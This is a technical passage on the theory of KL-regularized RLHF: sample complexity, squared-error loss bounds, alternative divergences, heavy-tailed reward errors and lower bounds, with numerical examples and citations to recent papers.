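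The next table compares the four methods on the example, assuming the rare response is best and the acceptable loss is 0.0001. The formulas leave out logarithms and constants, including the factor of 55 in the two-stage method, so only large differences are meaningful. For the last two methods, the number of samples is the number of rounds after which the average loss per round falls to ε.

| Method | Order of the number of samples | η = 1 | η = 10 |
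|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage sampling | η²D² + η/ε | 11,000 | 200,000 |
| KL-PCB | η·D²_π*/ε | 47,000 | 96 million |
| KL-UCB | η·d/ε | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| Greedy sampling | η·exp(2η)/ε | 74,000 | 49 trillion |

At η = 1 the four guarantees are within a factor of seven of each other, so the simplest method is a reasonable choice. At η = 10 the guarantees for the two methods that can direct their sampling toward promising responses are hundreds of times better than the guarantee for fixed data.

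The figure for greedy sampling at η = 10 is a worst case. The general formula ignores that, in this example, no policy can raise a response's probability more than a thousandfold above its reference value. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, greedy sampling performed about as well as methods with bonuses or margins. But at η = 20, which corresponds to the learned-reward recipe in the previous section, exp(2η) is about 2 × 10¹⁷. At such values, the theorem does not explain why ordinary RLHF, which adds neither a bonus nor a margin, works as well as it does.

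### Other penalties need different coverage

The KL penalty belongs to a family called f-divergences. Each member averages a convex function f of the probability ratio under the reference policy:

D_f(π‖π_ref) = E_{π_ref}[f(π(a)/π_ref(a))], with f(1) = 0.

The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), has f(x) = x·log x, and theorists call it reverse KL. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), has f(x) = −log x. It is large when the trained policy gives very little probability to responses that are likely under the reference policy, and some fine-tuning methods use it instead.

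Forward KL places no limit like exp(ηB) on the probability ratio. Its best policy is

π*(a) = π_ref(a)/(η·(λ − r(a))),

where λ is a number above the largest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with η = 10 and a true reward of 1 on the rare response, π* gives that response a probability of 90%. If π_ref gave it one chance in a billion, the figure would still be 90%, so C^π* can be arbitrarily large at a fixed η.

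Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) were the first to prove the rate 1/ε for forward KL, in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*. They write the loss as an expression evaluated at a single point on the path. The monotonicity argument does not carry over because the derivative of this expression involves a weighted skewness of the errors, which can be positive or negative even when the learned reward is too low everywhere. The general bound from strong convexity doesn't help much either, because the strong-convexity constant for forward KL in the L1 norm is proportional to the smallest reference probability.

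They avoid the path entirely. Let y(a) = 1 − π̂(a)/π*(a), the fraction by which training on r̂ lowers each probability. The loss is exactly

(1/η)·Σ π_ref(a)·φ(y(a)), where φ(y) = −y − log(1 − y).

The loss is also at most E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ], as for any penalty, and this difference equals −Σ π*(a)·Δ(a)·y(a). The Fenchel–Young inequality bounds the product of two numbers by a convex function of one plus the conjugate function of the other. Applied to twice this difference, it produces the exact loss again plus a remainder that no longer involves π̂. Subtracting the loss from both sides leaves, when Δ ≤ 0,

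J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2η·E_{π_ref}[(π*(a)/π_ref(a))²·Δ(a)²],

with J now containing the forward KL penalty. In the same form, the bound for reverse KL has the ratio to the first power. The square raises the number of samples for unrelated responses to order η·(C^π*)² times the number of prompt–response pairs, divided by ε. The authors do not know whether the second power is necessary. Their proof also uses Δ ≤ 0 to bound the remainder by a quadratic, so it does not transfer to optimistic rewards.

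If f is strongly convex, the number of samples needed does not depend on coverage. The standard example is the χ² penalty, with f(x) = (x − 1)²/2, whose second derivative is 1 everywhere. In their earlier paper on f-divergences, Zhao and colleagues prove that about η/(αε) samples from π_ref suffice, where α is the strong-convexity constant of f. Their method trains on the least-squares reward without a margin.

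The result follows from the general bound in the section on strong convexity, with a suitable norm. Measure a change v in the policy by the square root of Σ v(a)²/π_ref(a). The penalty is strongly convex in this norm with constant α/η, and the square of the dual norm of the error is E_{π_ref}[Δ²]. Therefore

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (η/(2α))·E_{π_ref}[Δ²].

The right side contains only the quantity that least squares controls.

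For reverse KL, f(x) = x·log x is not strongly convex over all ratios x, because its second derivative, 1/x, falls toward zero as x grows. This is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, which makes the penalty strongly convex as a function of the policy in the L1 norm, while the bound needs f to be strongly convex as a function of the ratio. For a rare response, the ratio can become very large while the probability changes little. If no ratio exceeds C, the second derivative is at least 1/C, and setting α = 1/C in the bound brings back the coverage factor. Forward KL is not strongly convex in the ratio either, because its second derivative, 1/x², falls even faster.

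In the example, under the χ² penalty at η = 10, each of the three errors in the first table causes a loss of 0.0050, compared with 0.0048, 0.313 and 0.643 under reverse KL. But the best policy under the χ² penalty hardly uses the rare response. With rewards between 0 and B, it raises no response's probability by more than a factor of 1 + ηB, which is 11 here. Even with a perfectly accurate reward, it gives the rare response a probability of only 1.1% when that response is the best one, compared with 95.7% under reverse KL.

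## What else does the argument assume?

Besides coverage, the squared bound depends on assumptions about training, the available policies, the penalty and the size of the errors. Relaxing some of these loosens the bound by only a constant factor, while relaxing others brings back a loss proportional to the error or leaves no best policy.

### Training that stops short of the optimum

So far, π̂ has been the exact maximizer of the learned objective, J(π) + E_π[Δ], but real training ends at some other policy π̃. Let ε_opt be π̃'s shortfall from π̂ on that objective. By the same identity as before, ε_opt = (1/η)·KL(π̃‖π̂).

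To find the true loss, split log(π̃/π*) into log(π̃/π̂) + log(π̂/π*) and average under π̃. Since log(π̂/π*) equals η·Δ minus a constant,

J(π*) − J(π̃) = ε_opt + [J(π*) − J(π̂)] + (E_π̃[Δ] − E_π̂[Δ]).

The bracket is the loss from exact training, at most (η/8)·osc(Δ)². The difference in average error is at most osc(Δ)/2 times the L1 distance between π̃ and π̂, and Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(2η·ε_opt). The three limits add up to a perfect square:

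J(π*) − J(π̃) ≤ (√ε_opt + √(η/8)·osc(Δ))².

Since 2√(ab) is at most a/2 + 2b, this gives the simpler bound

J(π*) − J(π̃) ≤ (3/2)·ε_opt + (3/8)·η·osc(Δ)².

The reward error still enters squared, with a constant three times larger, and the optimization shortfall ε_opt enters linearly. Once ε_opt is well below (η/8)·osc(Δ)², training the policy further barely improves the guarantee.

In the three-response example with error (0.4, 0, −0.4) and η = 1, suppose training stops at the policy proportional to π_ref·exp(0.5·r̂) instead of reaching the one proportional to π_ref·exp(r̂). Then ε_opt is 0.030 and the loss is 0.163, about twice the sum of ε_opt and the 0.052 loss from exact training. The reward error and the early stopping both make C too rare, so they reinforce each other. If the reward error has the opposite sign, the learned reward overrates C, and stopping early partly corrects for this.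 The loss is then 0.029, less than the 0.040 from exact training.

Developers can estimate ε_opt from samples. The adjusted reward R(a) = r̂(a) − (1/η)·log(π̃(a)/π_ref(a)) is the same for all responses only at π̂, and Zhang and Zhang prove that

ε_opt = (1/η)·log E_π̃[exp(η·R)] − E_π̃[R].

They use this expression as a training loss, computed on groups of sampled answers. With independently sampled groups, the expected loss is at most the true shortfall and approaches it as the group size grows, so small groups tend to make training look more complete than it is.

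How fast ε_opt shrinks depends on the method. Nika and colleagues prove that for log-linear policies with suitable features, an update resembling natural policy gradient makes the shortfall fall exponentially with the number of steps. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a much worse result for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. Even with a separate parameter for each response and exact gradients, the time it needs to come within ε of the best reward can grow exponentially in 1/√ε. Getting that close requires a light penalty, which lets early updates drive down the probability of the best responses and counteracts this strongly only after those responses have become exponentially rare. The result therefore mainly concerns light penalties, for which the squared bound was already weak.

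When training uses answers sampled from an older version of the policy, the update may no longer have π̂ as a resting point. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, show that for a broad class of updates there are only two ways to keep it. One is to reweight each whole answer by how much more likely it is under the optimal policy than under the old one, which is extremely noisy for long answers. The other is to keep the KL penalty and subtract the optimal soft value from the adjusted rewards. The average adjusted reward of a group of answers to the same prompt can be used as this value, because at the optimum all adjusted rewards are equal. With the KL penalty, old samples therefore need not change the policy that training aims for.

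Theorems that treat both kinds of error can still lose the square. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) shows that in each state of a multi-turn task, training under the penalty raises the average long-run value by at least (1/η)·KL(π̃‖π) − δ − 2ε. Here π is the policy before the update, δ is the optimizer's shortfall, and ε is the largest error in the estimated values. The term 2ε comes from bounding the error separately under each policy. Since the two averages differ by at most ε times the L1 distance between the policies, Pinsker's inequality improves the guarantee to

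(1/(2η))·KL(π̃‖π) − δ − η·ε².

### When only some policies are available

The squared bound still holds, with the same constant, if developers can choose only from a convex set of policies, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members. Here π* and π̂ are the best policies in that set under the true and learned rewards.

To see this, move from π̂ toward π*. The set contains every policy on the way, so the learned objective cannot initially rise. Because the KL penalty curves, the learned objective lies below its tangent at π̂ by (1/η)·KL(π*‖π̂) at π*. So π* scores lower than π̂ on the learned objective by at least x²/(2η), where x is the L1 distance between them, and

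J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ x·osc(Δ)/2 − x²/(2η) ≤ (η/8)·osc(Δ)².

The argument fails for a choice between two saved checkpoints, because the policies between them are not available. In the earlier two-response example, an error with spread δ reverses a true gap of δ/2. Suppose one checkpoint gives the better response with probability 90% and the other with probability 10%, so both have the same KL penalty. The table gives the loss at η = 1 from choosing between them by the learned objective.

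| Spread δ | Any mixture of the checkpoints allowed | Only the two checkpoints allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.0199 | 0.160 |
| 0.2 | 0.0050 | 0.080 |
| 0.1 | 0.0012 | 0.040 |

With only two options, the learned reward leads to the wrong checkpoint however small δ is, and the loss is 0.4·δ. In general, the loss from choosing the wrong checkpoint is at most osc(Δ)/2 times the L1 distance between the two, so the bound shrinks as they become more similar. Developers could make the loss scale with δ² again by sending a random share of requests to each checkpoint and choosing the share that maximizes the penalized objective, but they would have to keep both models running.

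The policies that a neural network can represent do not generally form a convex set. An equal mixture of two networks' policies is a valid policy, but there may be no setting of the weights that reproduces it. The original bound still applies if the network can represent the unrestricted Gibbs policy for the learned reward r̂, because that is then the best policy it can represent under r̂.

This settles a question left open by Nika and colleagues' comparison of RLHF and DPO, which reports a slower rate for RLHF with log-linear policies. They show that if the policy features can express every reward feature and the reference policy is log-linear, the best policy for a linear reward is also log-linear. Their learned reward is linear too, so the policy class contains its Gibbs policy, provided the parameters stay within a size limit. RLHF's regularized loss is then quadratic as well, and the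 slower rate comes from their analysis.

If the network cannot represent that Gibbs policy, even perfect training leaves some shortfall ε_opt. The perfect-square bound still limits the loss relative to the best unrestricted policy, but its cross term, √(η·ε_opt/2)·osc(Δ), is linear in the reward error when ε_opt is fixed. The linear loss in the checkpoint example comes from this term, since both checkpoints are far from the Gibbs policy.

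When the model class is restricted, the training method can also affect which policy results, as *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) notes. Maximizing the penalized objective minimizes KL(π̃‖π̂), where π̂ is the unrestricted Gibbs policy. Another method uses regression to make the adjusted rewards equal. When trained on samples from the reference policy, it minimizes the average of log²(π̃/π̂) under that policy.

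Training a network may also fail to reach the best policy. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a smooth family of policies in which, at every positive penalty weight, gradient descent can stop at a policy that is better than all its neighbors but not the best overall. It finds a related obstruction in multilayer networks. The penalized objective is concave in the response probabilities, but it need not be concave in a network's weights. For language models, we therefore need to measure ε_opt rather than assume it is negligible.

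### A different penalty in training and in judging

The squared bound judges the trained policy with the same η and reference policy that training used. Suppose training uses η′ instead of η. The trained policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(η′·r̂), which is the Gibbs policy at η for the reward (η′/η)·r̂. A wrong η therefore acts like a reward error of

(η′/η)·Δ + (η′/η − 1)·r.

If training uses η′ instead of the intended η, even a perfect learned reward has an effective error proportional to the true reward. In the three-response example, training at η′ = 1.2 instead of 1 has the same effect as a reward error of (0, 0.2, 0.4), and the loss is 0.0108. Halving the mismatch, to η′ = 1.1, reduces the loss to 0.0028, about a quarter as much.

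The effective error can be large because it scales with the range of the reward, not with the accuracy of the estimate. GRPO, for example, rescales rewards, which can make η effectively twice as large on some prompts as on others. Whichever value we take as correct, the effective error on the other prompts is between half the reward range and all of it.

Scale errors can also cancel. If the learned reward is uniformly 1.5 times too large, dividing η by 1.5 removes the error completely.

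A wrong reference policy has a similar effect. Training toward π_ref′ while judging with π_ref adds

(1/η)·log(π_ref′(a)/π_ref(a))

to the error on response a. If the new reference makes one response twice as likely, this is 0.69 at η = 1 but only 0.0007 at η = 1,000. Periodically replacing the reference with the latest policy is a much bigger change. After one complete round of training, the new reference is π̂, so the added error equals the learned reward itself, up to a constant.

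Under the original objective, that would be a large error. But developers who refresh the reference usually care about accuracy on a task, not a small regularized loss relative to the original reference. In Zhang and Zhang's experiments, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 33.0 with a fixed reference and 46.6 with periodic refreshes.

### Errors without a limit

The bounds with osc(Δ) are too loose to be useful if some responses have very large errors. If the errors are unbounded, an optimal policy may not exist, because the Gibbs policy exists only if the partition function Z, the average of exp(η·r̂) under the reference policy, is finite.

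A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than exp(−t·x) for every t > 0. If the learned reward is heavy-tailed under π_ref, Z is infinite at every η, and the learned objective has no maximum.

For example, suppose that all true rewards are 0 and that a fraction 1/x² of the reference policy's answers have a learned reward above x, for every x ≥ 1. The average learned reward is then 2. A policy that draws 1% of its answers from those with a learned reward above 1,000, which make up one in a million reference answers, and otherwise behaves like the reference has an average learned reward of about 22 and a KL divergence of 0.082 from the reference. A policy that instead draws 0.001% of its answers from those above one million also has an average learned reward of about 22, but its KL divergence is only 0.00015.

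*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. For any heavy-tailed learned reward with a finite average, some policies have an arbitrarily high average learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average hardly changes under these policies. Training can thus raise the learned objective without limit, with almost no gain in true reward. The paper notes that other policies also have a high learned reward, so training may instead move far from the reference, with an uncertain effect on true reward.

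Large errors in the other direction do less harm. If the learned reward severely underrates some responses, exp(η·Δ) stays below 1 and the Gibbs policy exists. But the variance of the error under π* can be infinite, which makes the leading term, (η/2)·Var_{π*}(Δ), infinite too. Suppose Δ = −s·X, where X exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5) under π*. Expanding the soft value for small s shows that the loss shrinks like s^1.5, so halving the error divides the loss by about 2.8 instead of 4. Any other tail exponent between 1 and 2 likewise replaces the 2 in the squared law.

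A language model with a limited context length has finitely many possible answers, so its reward errors are bounded. Kwa and colleagues point out that a finite distribution can still behave as if it were heavy-tailed if its values are large enough. An answer with reference probability p begins to dominate the Gibbs policy when η times its advantage in learned reward exceeds about log(1/p). For an answer with a probability of 10⁻³⁰, this threshold is 69, so at η = 20 an error of 3.5 would be enough.

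Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The rewards of 16,000 answers sampled from a chat model looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails. For random token sequences, the results were ambiguous for one of the models. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for typical answers, but its log probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and the KL divergence by 13.35. The penalty outweighs this gain unless η is above about 700.

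The paper describes these tests as only suggestive because they measured the reward and not its error. It also proves that if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit. It calls independence unrealistic for actual reward models.

One proposed remedy replaces KL with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

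D_α(π‖π_ref) = (1/(α − 1))·log E_{π_ref}[(π/π_ref)^α],

which approaches KL as α approaches 1 and penalizes large probability ratios more. In the example with 1/x² tails, both policies have a Rényi divergence of order 2 of about 4.6, although the KL divergence of one is over 500 times that of the other.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits how much the average learned reward can rise. The theorem covers tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, which includes many heavy tails but not 1/x². They also report that in experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the learned reward more consistent with the true one than KL did. The theorem does not restore the squared law, because its limit does not shrink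 to zero with the budget and applies to the learned reward rather than the true one. Hong and colleagues also list heavy-tailed errors as a case their proofs leave open.

### A KL budget instead of a penalty

Some developers fix the KL divergence instead of the penalty weight. They maximize the reward subject to KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ κ, or adjust the penalty weight during training until the divergence reaches a target. If the constraint binds, the solution is still a Gibbs policy, with η set so that the divergence equals κ. Let η* be the value of η for the true reward and η̂ the value for the learned one.

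The policies π* and π̂ then have the same KL divergence from the reference, so their penalties at η* cancel. The loss in plain true reward equals the loss in J at η*, and the usual identity gives

E_π*[r] − E_π̂[r] = (1/η*)·KL(π̂‖π*).

With a fixed KL budget, the squared law holds for the true reward alone, with no KL penalty subtracted. Under a fixed penalty, a small reward error generally changes the true reward in proportion to the error, because the policy can trade reward for a smaller divergence, which a fixed budget prevents.

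To find the size of the loss, note that π̂ is the Gibbs policy at η* for the reward (η̂/η*)·r̂. To first order, the effective error is Δ + c·r, where c is the relative change in η needed to keep the KL divergence at κ. This requires Cov_{π*}(r, Δ + c·r) = 0, so c = −Cov_{π*}(r, Δ)/Var_{π*}(r), and the leading term of the loss is

(η*/2)·Var_{π*}(Δ)·(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the error and the true reward under π*. The part of the error that is proportional to the true reward only changes its scale, and under a budget the scale does not matter.

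The table compares the two approaches in the three-response example. The fixed penalty uses η = 1, and the budget is 0.323, the KL divergence of the best policy at that η.

| Δ for A, B, C | Loss in J, fixed penalty | Loss in true reward, fixed penalty | Loss in true reward, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0, −0.4 | 0.0520 | 0.254 | 0 |
| 0, 0.4, 0 | 0.0182 | 0.0440 | 0.0183 |
| 0, 0.2, 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0213 | 0.0042 |

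The first error makes the learned reward equal to 0.4 + 0.6·r, so it has no effect under a KL budget. For the other errors, halving the error roughly halves the loss in true reward under the fixed penalty but cuts it to about a quarter under the budget.

This doesn't contradict the earlier result that a light penalty gives no fast rate for plain reward, because the comparison here is with the best policy that the budget allows, not with the best of all policies.

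The result also requires both policies to use the whole budget. If π̂ doesn't, the loss grows by 1/η* for each unit of KL divergence left unused. If the budget is large enough to allow a policy that always gives the best response, η* is infinite and the loss can again be linear in the error.

Heavy-tailed reward errors are an even worse case. When the KL divergence is capped, Kwa and colleagues expect training to make rare reward hacking more extreme and reduce quality elsewhere, leaving the true reward close to the reference policy's.

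### Errors that more data cannot remove

Some errors remain no matter how many comparisons developers collect, because the candidate rewards are too simple or the raters share a bias. Suppose that even with unlimited data the learned reward is off by up to ζ on each response. The spread of the error is then at most 2ζ, and the squared bound becomes (η/2)·ζ². The two-response example, where the learned reward reverses a true gap of ζ, comes close to this loss when η·ζ is small, so a loss of about this size can remain even with unlimited data.

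Hong and colleagues prove a corresponding result for learning from ratings over T rounds. Their method adds ζ to the exploration bonus, and its total loss is of order η·(d·log N + T·ζ²), up to logarithms, where d is the eluder dimension and N is the number of candidate rewards. The average loss per round therefore settles at order η·ζ². The method requires ζ as an input, but they outline a way to avoid this by running versions with different guesses of ζ and selecting among them.

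Two years earlier, Nika and colleagues gave a linear floor of 2ζ for RLHF in the same situation. At ζ = 0.01, that floor is 0.02, while the squared floor, (η/2)·ζ², is 0.00005 at η = 1 and 0.001 at η = 20. The squared floor is lower whenever η·ζ is below 4, the same threshold as for the squared and linear bounds on osc(Δ).

A bias shared by the raters has the same effect. Suppose two answers are equally good, but people choose the longer one 60% of the time. With more comparisons, a reward learned under the Bradley–Terry model converges to a difference of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 between them instead of zero. The squared bound on the resulting loss is about 0.02 at η = 1, but at η = 20 it is 0.41, no better than the linear bound.

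These floors assume the error is at most ζ on every response. If the data cover the responses poorly, the fitted reward can be off by more than ζ, even if some candidate reward is within ζ everywhere. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by collecting ratings on responses from the policy they are training.

### Preferences that come from no reward

If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward can explain their choices. The goal is then to find an equilibrium policy, as in the work of Wu and colleagues, which no other policy beats on average once both policies' penalties are counted. A policy's loss is how far its penalized win rate against its strongest opponent falls below one half.

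Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove a squared bound for this loss. In their model, the probability that one response beats another depends on a matrix applied to the features of the two responses, so preferences can form cycles. Developers estimate the matrix and use the equilibrium policy for that estimate.

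The proof uses the strong convexity of the penalty. Let x be the L1 distance between the learned policy and its strongest opponent, e the typical size of the error in the matrix on the learned policy's responses, and α the strong-convexity constant of the penalty before it is multiplied by 1/η. Up to constants, the loss is at most x·e + e², because the same estimate is used for both policies and only the difference between them matters. The loss is at least of order (α/η)·x². These two bounds together limit x to order (η/α + √(η/α))·e and the loss to order (η/α + 1)·e².

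The additional e² comes from the curvature of the function that turns scores into probabilities, so it remains even under a very heavy penalty. The bound holds for any strongly convex penalty, and the argument doesn't need a formula for the best policy. Without strong convexity, the same argument gives only a bound that is linear in the error.

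## How many comparisons does the square save?

When developers fit a reward to n comparisons, its error typically shrinks like 1/√n. If the loss is proportional to the error, cutting the loss to a tenth takes a hundred times as many comparisons. If the loss is proportional to the squared error, it shrinks like 1/n, so ten times as many are enough. Theorists call 1/√n the slow rate and 1/n the fast rate. The savings in practice depend on the constants, which we can calculate for a simple kind of reward.

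### The loss for a linear reward

Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, r(a) = θᵀφ(a), where φ(a) lists the features and θ lists their unknown weights. Developers estimate the weights as θ̂, so the reward error is Δ(a) = (θ̂ − θ)ᵀφ(a). The leading term of the loss, (η/2)·Var_{π*}(Δ), becomes

(η/2)·(θ̂ − θ)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ).

Σ is the covariance matrix of the features across π*'s answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Features that never vary within a prompt have no effect on training, so d is the number of features that do vary.

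Now suppose each comparison uses two responses, a and a′, that π* produces independently for a random prompt. The label depends on θ only through θᵀx, where x = φ(a) − φ(a′). The Fisher information, which is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood, measures how much a label reveals about θ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison contributes

σ′(θᵀx)·xxᵀ, with σ′(t) = σ(t)·(1 − σ(t)).

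If the two responses have nearly equal rewards, σ′ is close to its maximum of 1/4. The average of xxᵀ is 2Σ, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw. So n comparisons contribute n·(1/4)·2Σ = nΣ/2. For large n, the error of a maximum-likelihood estimate averages zero and has a covariance equal to the inverse of the information, here (2/n)·Σ⁻¹. The expected value of (θ̂ − θ)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ) is then the trace of Σ·(2/n)·Σ⁻¹, which is 2d/n, and

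expected loss ≈ (η/2)·(2d/n) = η·d/n.

Σ cancels because when a feature varies little under π*, its weight is hard to learn, but errors in that weight also matter little. If the pairs come from another policy with feature covariance Σ′, the trace of Σ·Σ′⁻¹ replaces d.

We can check the formula on a single prompt with two equally good, equally likely responses, where d = 1. Half of the sampled pairs contain the same response twice and give no information about the reward gap. The other n/2 comparisons estimate the gap with variance 4/(n/2) = 8/n. The loss is η/8 times the squared error in the gap, so its average is η/n, which matches the formula. Always comparing the two different responses would halve the average loss.

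### Fast and slow rates in numbers

For the slow rate, suppose instead that the loss equals the typical reward error, √(2d/n), which is the standard deviation of Δ under π*. Reaching a loss of ε then takes 2d/ε² comparisons, compared with ηd/ε at the fast rate. The table uses d = 100.

| Acceptable loss ε | Fast rate, η = 1 | Fast rate, η = 20 | Slow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 200,000 | 2 million |
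| 0.001 | 100,000 | 2 million | 200 million |

The fast rate divides the number of comparisons needed by 2/(ηε). The saving grows as the target error ε shrinks, and it disappears when ε rises to 2/η, which is 0.1 at η = 20.

Xiong and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected 1.4 million more. Suppose a reward is linear in 4,096 features, about as many as the last layer of a mid-sized language model produces. With 2.9 million ideal comparisons, the formula gives a loss of 0.0014 at η = 1, and matching that at the slow rate would take about 4 billion comparisons. At η = 20 the loss is 0.028, and matching it at the slow rate would take 10 million. So for a penalty like the one in the learned-reward recipe from the section on error size, the square reduces the number of comparisons needed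 by a factor of 3.5, compared with more than a thousand at η = 1.

These figures are optimistic. Real reward models also train the layers that produce the features, so d has no exact value, and the comparisons they learn from do not come from π*. However, d describes the reward, not the policy. Xiong and colleagues argue that judging a simple quality such as politeness takes a much smaller model than writing the text, and cite evidence that even compact models can score responses accurately.

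### What lopsided comparisons cost

If people almost always prefer one response to the other, one more vote adds little information about the size of the reward gap, because the Fisher information is proportional to σ′, which falls quickly as the gap grows.

| Reward gap | Preferred response wins | σ′ | Comparisons needed, relative to a gap of 0 | exp(gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
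| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 38 | 148 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5,500 | 22,026 |

This explains a factor of exp(B) in the 2024 theorems of Zhao and colleagues, where rewards lie between 0 and B. Their two-stage method needs a number of ratings proportional to B² when people rate responses directly, but exp(B) replaces B² when people compare responses. Comparisons determine how accurately the fitted reward predicts people's choices. Converting an error in the predicted probabilities into an error in rewards means dividing by the slope of the logistic function, which may be as small as about exp(−B). Rescaling the reward does not remove the factor, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale.

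The printed proof has a slip at this step. It replaces a squared difference in probabilities with exp(−B) times the squared difference in rewards, but the squared slope σ′² can be as small as about exp(−2B). The factor exp(B) is still correct up to a constant, and it follows from an earlier line of the proof that contains the square roots of the probabilities. When a reward difference changes slightly, the squared changes in √p and √(1 − p) add up to σ′/4 times the squared change in the difference, so σ′ appears only to the first power.

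The worst case requires every compared pair to have a reward gap of B. In the three-response example, where the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, suppose the reward of each response is a free parameter, so d = 2. Pairs drawn from π* then give an expected loss of about 3.2/n at η = 1, compared with 2/n if the rewards were equal. The unequal rewards therefore raise the number of comparisons needed for a given loss by a factor of about 1.6, while exp(B) is about 7.4.

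### How theorists reached the fast rate

The first fast rate came from work on a different problem. In *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that explores an unknown environment without rewards and tries to maximize the entropy of its path, a measure of how unpredictable the path is. Entropy also serves as a penalty when rewards are present, and for that case they proved that the number of samples needed grows like η/ε times a polynomial in the number of states S, actions A and steps H. Without the penalty, the best possible order is H³SA/ε². They credited the improvement to the smoothness that the penalty introduces and to the explicit formula for the best policy.

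For exploration without rewards, the fast method's sample bound has a large polynomial factor. It needs on the order of H⁸S⁴A/ε samples, while a simpler method in the same paper needs about H³SA/ε². With ten states and ten steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the fast method needs fewer samples only when ε is below 10⁻⁸.

Nine months later, in the first theory of RLHF with the KL penalty, Xiong and colleagues still obtained the slow rate. For a linear reward, their method of collecting fresh comparisons needs about

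d²/(γ²·ε²), with γ = 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)),

comparisons, where B limits the size of the weights. It uses batches of d/(γ²ε²) comparisons and repeats them roughly d·log d times, which accounts for d². Since γ is just σ′(B), this bound has a factor of about exp(2B), the square of the later one. For d = 100, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, it comes to 2.6 billion comparisons, while the calculation for a linear reward gives 10,000 at η = 1.

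A sharper use of the same bound would not have helped. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) examines the guarantee that Xiong and colleagues give for a fixed dataset. That guarantee is proportional to the distance between the average features of π* and a reference vector, measured in units of the remaining uncertainty. If every response's feature vector has length at most 1, n responses cannot reduce the uncertainty in any direction below order 1/√n. The guarantee therefore cannot shrink faster than 1/√n, however well the data cover π*.

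In November 2024, Zhao and colleagues proved the fast rate for ratings and for comparisons. For small ε, their two-stage method needs on the order of (η/ε)·log N samples, where N is the number of candidate rewards or, for an infinite class, the number needed to approximate every candidate closely. For a linear reward, log N is d times a logarithm, so the bound matches ηd/ε up to logarithms, constants and the factor for the reward range. Later papers weakened the coverage assumptions and extended the rate to forward KL. For forward KL, Zhao and colleagues also proved, through lower bounds, that 1/ε is the best possible rate and that the slow rate returns when the penalty is weak.

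### Can any method beat the square?

The 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues also shows how few samples could possibly suffice. For every ε below 1/256 and every η above 4, there is a problem on which any method needs at least on the order of

min(η·log N/ε, log N/ε²)

samples to reach a loss of ε. The same bound holds for ratings and for comparisons.

The construction has M equally common prompts with two responses each, which the reference policy gives with equal probability. For every prompt, one response is better by c, and a coin flip decides which. Suppose people make T comparisons, so each prompt receives T/M on average. The better response wins each comparison with probability of only about 1/2 + c/4, and telling this apart from the opposite case takes on the order of 1/c² votes. If T/M is well below that, then on a constant fraction of the prompts any method will give the better response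 a probability of at most one half. The loss on such a prompt is at least that of the uniform policy,

(1/η)·log cosh(ηc/2),

which is about ηc²/8 when ηc is small.

The problem is hardest when the gap c is as large as it can be without being detectable. When ε is well below 1/η, setting c = 8√(ε/η) produces a loss of order ε, and detecting the gap takes about M/c² comparisons, which is of order ηM/ε. When ε is larger, the loss from an undetected gap is proportional to c, so c must be of order ε and detection takes order M/ε² comparisons. The construction contains 2^M reward functions, one for each sequence of coin flips, so log N is proportional to M, as the theorem requires. The proof incorrectly gives N = M.

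A simple method comes within a constant factor of this limit. It compares the two responses to each prompt T/M times, fits the gap and trains on it. By the earlier two-response calculation, its expected loss is about ηM/(2T). With 1,000 prompts and η = 10, it needs 5 million comparisons to reach a loss of 0.001. The constants in the proof guarantee only that every method needs at least about 20,000.

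A reward learned from n samples generally has an error of order 1/√n, so a loss proportional to the cube of the error would shrink like n^(−1.5). The lower bound rules out this rate for all methods, including those that hedge between possible rewards or never fit a reward. In the worst case, a better method can improve only constants and logarithmic factors, though it may gain more on problems with extra structure.

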